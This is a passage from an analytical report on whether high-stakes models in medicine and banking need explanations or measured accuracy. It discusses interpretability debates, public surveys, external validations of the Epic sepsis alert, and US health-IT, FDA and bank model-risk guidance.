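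London replies that the model correctly predicted who would die under existing practice, and that using it for a different decision would be the mistake. His rule that hospitals should use a system only for decisions it has been tested on would prevent this. But someone has to notice that the decision is different, and reading the model's weights is a much safer way to do so than a trial in which asthmatics are sent home. Inspecting a model can therefore reveal more possible failures before anyone is hurt, though it cannot show how often they occur.

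The analogy is also weaker for software because a tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model's performance can depend on local scanners, records and treatment habits. A good trial in one hospital is therefore limited evidence about another, unless that hospital checks the tool on its own patients. Conditions also change over time. In a 2020 talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi gave the example of a pandemic, when a model's predictions may become wrong before anyone has updated it.

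Cinà and colleagues object that hospitals do not treat all their tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because "there are failure modes we want to be able to control." This is fair, but it supports a narrower demand than full explanation. An operator mainly needs to know how the images go wrong and what to do about it, and some of that knowledge can come from testing.

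### Why a less accurate tool might help patients more

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) accept that the comparison with drugs is a strong argument against banning black boxes. But they deny that it settles which system to prefer when a hospital can choose between an opaque one and an interpretable one, whose workings its users can follow.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that an accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases. If they follow a 95% accurate black box in 40% of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and rely on their own judgement in the rest, they will be right 86% of the time. If they instead follow a 90% accurate interpretable tool in 80% of cases, they will be right 88% of the time, so the less accurate tool will help more patients. Hatherley and colleagues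 say this could justify building interpretable systems even if doctors' preference for them is a prejudice.

Some evidence suggests that doctors behave this way. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results, which is more common among experts and when the program seems opaque. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), a study of professionals who treat heart disease, still lists the lack of explanations among the main barriers to adoption. However, doctors' stated views of a tool may not predict how they use it. In the research Ghassemi presented in 2020, experts rated advice as less reliable when they were told it came from an AI system, but it influenced their decisions just as much. If that is typical, surveys of doctors' attitudes overestimate how often opaque programs will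 go unused.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that better diagnosis does not guarantee better health. Doctors may misread a probability, or respond to a correct warning with the wrong treatment. In 2023 they wrote that there was a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI systems had benefited patients. This is a serious objection to relying on accuracy scores, but a weaker one to London's full proposal, because a trial that measures patients' health would reflect the effects of advice that doctors ignored or misunderstood. They differ more about what to do before such a trial exists. London expects the less accurate system to lead to more deaths unless someone shows otherwise, while Hatherley and colleagues think it is often uncertain in advance which system will do more good.

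They are less convincing when they suggest that accuracy may matter less for a tool that only draws a doctor's attention to something. They cite a pathologist who said that software for marking suspicious areas "doesn't have to be very accurate", because he would look at those areas himself. That may be true of false alarms, but if he looks less carefully at the unmarked areas, he may miss the tumours the software missed.

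There may also be no need to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose work Hatherley and colleagues discuss, argues that simple models often match deep learning on data such as blood results and diagnoses. She would allow a black box in high-stakes decisions only after developers had shown that no interpretable model performs as well. Cinà and colleagues describe an interpretable model that predicted strokes as well as the most accurate alternatives. London's objection to interpretable models does not apply in such cases, because choosing one does not reduce accuracy.

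### Whether an explanation shows that an output is right

Many developers instead keep the black box and add a second program to explain its outputs. This program may produce a heat map of the areas of a scan that most influenced the result, or list the most influential entries in a patient's records.

Ghassemi and two co-authors argued in 2021 that such explanations can help people study a model's behaviour over many cases, but that a doctor cannot rely on them to decide whether to believe a single output. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group reasoned that users often cannot judge whether an explanation makes sense for the patient in front of them, and fall back on intuition. For example, a heat map may highlight a shadow on a lung without showing whether the model classified it as a tumour, a scar or a flaw in the image. A doctor who would have examined the same shadow may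 then assume that the model reasoned as she would.

An explanation helps a doctor spot errors only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong, and developers can test for that. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and its heat map looks sensible in 80% of cases whether the tool is right or wrong. After seeing a sensible map, the doctor should still put the chance that the tool is right at 90%. If instead the map looks sensible in 80% of the correct cases but only 40% of the wrong ones, a sensible map raises that chance to about 95%, and an odd one lowers it to 75%. By checking only the cases with odd maps, she would review 24% of the outputs and find 60% of the errors.

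Heat maps are meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on. In 2022 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues examined seven ways of producing them for chest X-rays, across ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Harvard Catalyst reports that the heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. One suspected cause, according to The Decoder, was that the methods produce a grid of 14 by 14 pixels and stretch it over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. A doctor cannot tell from a misplaced heat map whether it misrepresents what the model relied on or correctly shows that the model relied on something irrelevant.

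Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mainly to images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning, whereas a glucose reading does. If an explanation shows that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, a doctor has reason to distrust that prediction and report the problem. Explanations are useful in such cases, but they expose only errors that look strange to someone with medical knowledge. A doctor would miss a wrong prediction with a plausible explanation, and the explanation might make the doctor more confident in it. In her 2020 talk, Ghassemi described an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the model's formula. She argued that doctors instead need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like theirs.

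*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, recommends experiments that would help settle whether accuracy is enough. Researchers would give some doctors predictions with explanations and others the same predictions without them, then compare how often each group accepts good advice and rejects bad advice.

### What members of the public choose

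Patients bear the consequences of this choice, and three groups of researchers have asked members of the public what they would prefer. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest project, seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain.

When asked only how important it was for people to be able to understand an AI system, most respondents said it was important. Samples representative of the American and British populations gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5 across some twenty uses of AI. In both countries, ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and almost 0.6 points higher where the system allocated something scarce. High stakes and scarcity each raised the ratings in an experiment that varied them separately,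 for example in decisions about who gets a vaccine. An earlier study of 170 people found no significant difference between systems that decide and systems that only advise a person. In another study, respondents still rated explanation as more than moderately important for systems that were 90% accurate.

In the last two studies, participants had to trade explainability against accuracy by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average they favoured accuracy, both in a group of 112 and in a representative American sample of 1,344. They favoured it more when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made participants value explanation more. In the larger study, the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny, at 0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations. The overall preference for accuracy was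 clearer but still modest, with the average answer about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint.

The way the question was asked may have influenced this result. Nussberger and colleagues told participants that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, and that in practice it is often less explainable. They acknowledge that the word "mistakes" may have made accuracy more attractive. Few people would want a system that was "not at all accurate" to allocate a vaccine, even if they understood the system well.

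*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in England, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing experts and discussing four scenarios. The jurors chose between three imaginary systems. System A was 75% accurate and gave a full explanation, B was 85% accurate and gave a partial one, and C was 95% accurate and gave none. The figures appear in *Project explAIn* (2019), a report by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, which helped to commission the juries.

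| Scenario | Chose A (75%, full explanation) | Chose B (85%, partial) | Chose C (95%, none) | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the medical cases, jurors mostly cared about the result. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Explanations mattered more to them outside medicine, partly because reasons could help expose bias, and partly because people could learn from the reasons and improve their prospects. A stroke patient in an emergency usually cannot use an explanation the way an unsuccessful job applicant can.

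With only 36 jurors, the exact shares mean little, and the two juries differed on the recruitment scenario. The Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B. The accuracy figures used also made accuracy look very valuable, since moving from A to C cuts the errors in 1,000 diagnoses from 250 to 50. Someone who would give up an explanation for that improvement might not give it up to cut errors from 60 to 50, which may be closer to a real choice between models. The ICO acknowledged that some experts consider the trade-off artificial, and that stressing the systems' accuracy without their limitations may have led jurors to trust them too readily.

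A Danish survey seems to show the opposite preference. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), 1,027 adults from a sample designed to represent the population each made 12 choices between imaginary hospital systems that differed in six ways. The researchers then calculated how much each difference influenced the choices. Whether a physician had final responsibility carried 46.8% of the weight, explanation 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8%, and performance only 6.6%. The rest went to whether the system diagnosed or planned treatment (3.0%) and how severe the disease was (1.5%).

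Much of the conflict probably comes from the options each study offered. In a survey like the Danish one, the weight of a feature depends on the gap between its best and worst versions. Explanation ranged from as good as a physician's to none at all, while performance ranged only from as good as a physician's to "significantly better", so getting an explanation never meant accepting more errors than a doctor would make. Ploug and colleagues say that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight. In the English juries, by contrast, the system with the full explanation was less accurate than a human expert. A person can consistently refuse an explanation that brings more errors than a doctor makes and still prefer an explanation to further improvement on the doctor. The Danish survey also described performance in words, while the juries had percentages, and its introduction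 warned that AI systems sometimes make errors or treat patients unfairly.

The Danish scores also imply that, other things being equal, respondents on average preferred an unexplained system with a physician responsible for the decision to an explained system that was itself responsible. They may have wanted someone to answer for mistakes, or expected the physician to catch them. Making a physician responsible provides someone to answer for mistakes, but a physician who cannot tell which outputs are wrong cannot prevent the resulting errors.

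All three projects predate the wide use of chatbots. The juries met in February 2019, and the last paper appeared in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents pictured systems that either gave reasons or did not. Because a chatbot will give reasons for almost any answer, the respondents' preferences may not apply to chatbots.

The researchers also told people how well each system performed, as if this were already known. None of them asked whether people would accept an unexplained system whose failures nobody had measured, or how much they would give up to have those failures measured. The Danish question about testing for discrimination came closest, and such testing mattered more than twice as much to respondents as performance did.

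## A hospital sepsis alert: a tool adopted before its misses were measured

Hospitals that adopted the Epic Sepsis Model got most of what they knew about its accuracy from the company that sold it, Epic Systems. They were in a similar position to people in the surveys of public attitudes, who were told how accurate each imaginary system was. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's records software, and the company released the model as part of that software in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by June 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test with much worse results than Epic's.

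In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals, and prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives. But its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes, and doctors often can't be sure of the diagnosis until afterwards.

### What the alert caught and what it missed

The first version of the model combines weighted entries from a patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and drug orders, into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. When the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, an alert prompts a nurse or doctor to consider treating the patient for sepsis. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan chose 6.

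*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 admissions to Michigan's academic medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. It reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the paper found 0.63.

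Out of every 1,000 admissions, 66 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44. It also flagged 159 patients who did not have sepsis, so staff would have had to check 181 patients, or 18% of the total, to find 22 cases. An alert raised the probability that a patient had sepsis from nearly 7% to 12%. Without an alert, the probability was still about 5%, so a nurse could not safely treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

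Staff had also recognised many of the 22 without help, and only about five had not received timely antibiotics. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the patients the model missed still got antibiotics in time. The other 40%, about 18 patients per 1,000 admissions, did not.

According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had used a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more patients, and the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a different threshold would not have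 closed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These are the five per 1,000 who did not get timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long an assessment takes and what the hospital would use instead. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes Epic's own analysis, in which the model flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS, an older set of simple criteria.

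### When the clock starts

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic was not wrong in its analysis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Hospitals bill inconsistently, and a model trained on Epic's definition learns to predict the cases that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise them.

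In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues showed how much the timing matters. Using 77,582 admissions to Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, they calculated the first version's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
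|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row looks good partly because it includes scores from after the onset of sepsis. Antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the score. In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so staff would have done about as well by choosing patients at random. This test is severe because it uses only scores from before the first related order, often just a blood test for lactate, which leaves the model less data. But an alert is meant to draw attention to patients whom clinicians do not yet suspect, and the last row comes closest to measuring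 that.

Results also varied between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that 31% of alerts in two Houston emergency departments went to patients with sepsis, a much higher share than Michigan's. But the model caught only 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A good warning system could save more lives at those hospitals.

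Conditions within one hospital can also change quickly. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later found that the share of patients setting off an alert each day had risen from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but nurses still had to deal with them.

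### The second version

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own records, and it uses Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires both organ damage and orders for cultures and antibiotics, which are signs that a doctor suspected infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States.

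The table converts the published rates into approximate counts per 1,000 patients.

| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | Version 2, MetroHealth (Cleveland), 2023–24 | Version 2, Mass General Brigham, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 66 | 41 | 18 | 29 |
| Caught | 22 | 25 | 11 | 24 |
| Missed | 44 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| False alarms | 159 | 163 | 40 | 188 |
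| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 13% | 20% | 11% |

The second version catches a larger share of cases, but at Michigan it produces about as many false alarms as the first. The comparison is rough, because the studies defined sepsis differently and the later ones included emergency patients who went home the same day. These patients are easy to tell apart from people with sepsis, so including them raises the AUC. Counting only patients admitted from the emergency departments lowered the AUC at Mass General Brigham from 0.89 to 0.75.

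For the middle two columns, Wong and colleagues set each hospital's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth, so a hospital that borrows its threshold from another may get a very different mix of errors. They also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before staff had a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers the share the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

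The second version depends much less on clinicians having already acted. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no fall when they counted only scores from before antibiotics or cultures, but the AUC dropped to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate order. The AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 to 0.94 across the three definitions they compared, under which between 1.2% and 2.9% of the same 198,494 visits involved sepsis.

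These AUCs mostly use each patient's highest score, whereas staff receive alerts one at a time. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated the AUC per patient and per score at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. The AUC per patient was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. The AUC per score, judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. They used the version without local training, and the AUC fell less in the two studies of locally trained models.

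Many hospitals let staff mute alerts for a few hours, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden of alerts. In the Tufts data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that staff needed. A hospital therefore has to test both the model and the alert with its muting rules in place.

Once a hospital relies on the alerts, testing them becomes harder. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders count towards the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert itself can make a patient more likely to be recorded as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to the second version, which suggests that this effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, with scores hidden from staff, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for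 patient care. Mass General Brigham avoided this problem by running its silent test, which lasted more than five months, before deciding whether to use the model.

None of these tests measured whether patients lived longer. Dutta and colleagues cite one study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified them by billing codes. If staff became more alert to sepsis and diagnosed more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen without any lives being saved. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

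### Which hospitals test their models

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, which had 2,425 responses according to the University of Minnesota. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those took models from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. So of every 100 hospitals, about 65 used models, and about 25 of those had not checked the models' accuracy locally.

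Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed their own models. These hospitals are more likely to have the staff and data for the work. The pattern is still worrying, because a hospital that buys a model knows less about how it was built than one that developed it. The survey also relied on hospitals' own reports, and "tested for accuracy" could describe any of the tests that produced Kamran and colleagues' AUCs of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47.

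ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Most evaluated their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after adoption, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Three-quarters said that more than one group was responsible for evaluation. This can bring in more expertise, but each group may also assume that another has done the work.

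Small hospitals are short of staff, and they also see too few sepsis cases to measure an alert's accuracy precisely in one year. If a hospital sees 60 cases a year and the alert catches 36, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 72%. The hospital would need several years of data to find out whether its model works as well as one elsewhere, and Epic might replace the model in the meantime. To test the alert locally, such hospitals probably have to pool results with similar ones or get help from a larger system.

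### What regulators ask for

Since the start of 2025, a US rule known as HTI-1 has required vendors to give hospitals what regulators call a "model card" for predictive tools supplied with certified records software. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* says the card shows "how AI tools were developed, trained, and validated." The rule sets no minimum accuracy and does not require hospitals to test anything.

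A model card that repeated the tool's accuracy figures would have added little, because hospitals already had them in an information sheet from Epic. A card that explained how Epic defined sepsis and dated its onset would have been more useful, because those details gave a reader with statistical training good reason to doubt the figures. A hospital without such a reader would still have gained little.

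ASTP proposed removing the requirement on 22 December 2025, in a rule called HTI-5. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) lists reducing the burden on developers among the proposal's aims. The office also cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. But Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* notes that the duties it would remove were among the only federal transparency rules for AI in healthcare.

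The point about utility has some merit, because producing documents that nobody reads costs money without protecting patients. But ASTP proposed withdrawing the duties less than a year after they took effect, which left little time for any benefit to appear. In late August 2026 ASTP/ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposal, so the disclosure duties remained in force.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence before software goes on sale only if the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In guidance issued in September 2022, the FDA listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. The guidance shows how the agency interprets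 the law, but it does not bind companies or courts.

The FDA replaced that guidance with a more permissive version in January 2026. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This spares developers from adding options that no doctor would choose, but clinicians may find a single recommendation easier to follow without checking. A sepsis alert fits the condition about independent review poorly, because the second version of Epic's model combines 66 features and staff have little time to work out why the score rose.

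Some developers have gone through FDA review. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) describes the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which places patients in four risk groups. In the external validation, its AUC was 0.81, and in-hospital mortality rose from 0% in the lowest-risk group to 18.2% in the highest. That AUC is no better than those of Epic's second version, though the patients differ. But Epic's first model reached hundreds of hospitals without the kind of FDA review that the ImmunoScore's developers had to pass before selling it.

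## Bank models: scrutiny in proportion to what depends on the model

US hospitals can use a predictive model from their software supplier without testing it on their own patients, and many do. US bank supervisors, by contrast, have advised banks since 2011 to test the models they rely on, including the ones they buy, and to put the most work into the models that matter most. For example, a bank may use one model to estimate how much its traders could lose tomorrow and another to choose which customers get a leaflet about savings accounts. The first calls for more testing because an error in it could threaten the bank, whereas an error in the second would only waste postage.

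### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's reference number. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a crisis, and too few people inside the banks had challenged the models.

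The guidance defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on "incorrect or misused model outputs and reports," as quoted by the website State of AI. The word "misused" covers cases like the pneumonia model, whose predictions were correct but would have been dangerous to use in deciding whom to send home.

The main safeguard was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve described as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. It depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus rises when the model goes live has the wrong incentives, and one who can't follow the mathematics will miss the errors. Even a competent reviewer with the right incentives is of little use if the trading desk can ignore her.

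Validation had three parts. Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which mortgage borrowers will default. Reviewers first examine its conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and data. If every loan in the data dates from years of rising house prices, the model was built without evidence of what happens when prices fall. Once the model is in use, staff monitor whether the borrowers and the market still resemble those it was built on. They also compare its forecasts with outcomes. If it predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank has to adjust or replace it.

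The OCC (2011) warned that these measures could reduce model risk but not eliminate it, so banks should also limit what a model is used for and supplement its results with other information. The OCC thus asked banks for some explanation, some measurement and some process safeguards. It set no numerical thresholds, and a bank that depended less on models could do less of each.

### Counting the days when losses exceed the forecast

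Supervisors have a much more exact test for one kind of model. Large banks estimate each day how much their trading positions could lose by the next day. An estimate of $50 million at the 99% level means the loss should exceed $50 million on only one day in a hundred. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, set out a way to check such estimates against about a year of results.

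A year has roughly 250 trading days, so losses should exceed a sound 99% estimate on 2.5 of them on average. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceedances is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Supervisors put a bank in the green zone if it has up to four exceedances, in the yellow zone if it has five to nine, and in the red zone if it has ten or more. The table gives the chance of each result for a sound model and for three that underestimate losses.

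| How often losses really exceed the estimate | Average exceedances a year | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days (sound) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% of days | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% of days | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% of days | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model lands in the red zone about once in 4,000 years, so supervisors can presume that a model in that zone is faulty. The yellow zone is ambiguous because, among 40 banks with sound models, about four would land there each year by chance. Supervisors therefore ask for an explanation and usually raise the capital the bank must hold. In the 1996 version, a multiplier in the capital formula rose from 3 in the green zone to between 3.4 and 3.85 in the yellow and 4 in the red.

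A green result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that is wrong twice as often as it should be still gets a green result 44% of the time. Exactly four exceedances, which still counts as green, is more likely from that model (18%) than from a sound one (13%). Supervisors could lower the limit for green to two exceedances, but they would then question 46% of sound models. With four years of data and a limit of 14 exceedances, they would question only about 8% of sound models and miss about 10% of models that are wrong twice as often as they should be. By then, however, the bank may hold different investments and have changed the model.

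Suppose a supervisor thinks a model is equally likely to be sound, with losses exceeding its estimates on 1% of days, or bad, with losses exceeding them on 5%. A day without an exceedance should raise her confidence that the model is sound only from 50% to 51%, because such a day has a 99% chance of occurring under the sound model and a 95% chance under the bad one. An exceedance should lower it from 50% to 17%. But 92% of sound models have at least one exceedance in a year, so a bank that discarded each model after its first would discard nearly all of its good ones within a year.

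The test also misses some serious failures. If the estimate is $50 million, a loss of $51 million and a loss of $500 million each count as one exceedance. Five exceedances in one week count the same as five spread over a year, although the cluster suggests that the model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent. The test is quick only because every trading day produces a result to compare with the forecast, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether its mortgage model was right.

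### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, issued by the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13 and by the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* ties the effort a bank should make to the model's "materiality", which depends on exposure (for example, the size of the portfolio the model affects) and purpose (such as whether the bank uses it to meet a regulatory requirement). For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than keep it on a list, watch its performance, and notice if people start to rely on it for something important. Aviation also scales its demands to the consequences of failure, but DO-178C lists the objectives for each level. Under the bank guidance, each bank judges materiality for itself and chooses its own tests.

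Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent business need prevents this, the agencies advise them to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Purchased models need validation too, even when the vendor keeps the code secret, because the bank can still compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes.

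*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new guidance, finds that the new text keeps the three parts of validation but describes them in much less detail. It omits the discussion of how to check daily loss estimates against results, and the passages on validators' pay and whom they report to. It also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. A separate department can indeed rubber-stamp a model, but an examiner can see from an organisation chart whether the reviewers answer to the model's builders, whereas judging the rigour of a review means redoing some of it.

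The agencies now define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the older definition covered adverse consequences of any kind. They do not specify whose finances they mean, but their measures of materiality concern the bank's own business. A model that wrongly refuses loans to a few hundred people could rank low on those measures, so the reason for testing it would have to come from consumer protection law. The agencies also exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. That would leave out an ordinary accounting system, even if a great deal depended on its figures.

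The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The previous figure was $1 billion, according to Orrick. The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism." In a footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. An examiner who finds an untested model therefore has to argue that the lack of testing is unsafe at that bank, rather than just point to a step the bank skipped.

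The OCC (2026) said it wanted to reduce unnecessary burden, and the cover letter to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) cites fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback. Some evidence suggests that banks had taken the old text more literally than regulators intended. The OCC had already had to tell community banks that they did not need to validate every model every year (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). But complaints from the industry will tend to be about excessive validation, which wastes money, because a bank that validates too little may not find out until a crisis.

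### Leaving out generative AI

The new guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning, such as a program that scores loan applications. It does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. In a footnote, the agencies say they excluded these systems because they are "novel and rapidly evolving," and tell banks to use their existing risk management and governance practices to determine the right controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. A bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about fees therefore has to decide how much testing is enough without advice written for that purpose.

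American Banker's article accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models and that the uncertainty was slowing careful adoption. It objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it. The old guidance dealt with individual models, each with an owner and an independent validator, but one AI agent's output may become the next agent's input, so a mistake can pass through a whole process. Banks must now work out for themselves how to oversee the tools whose failures they know least about.

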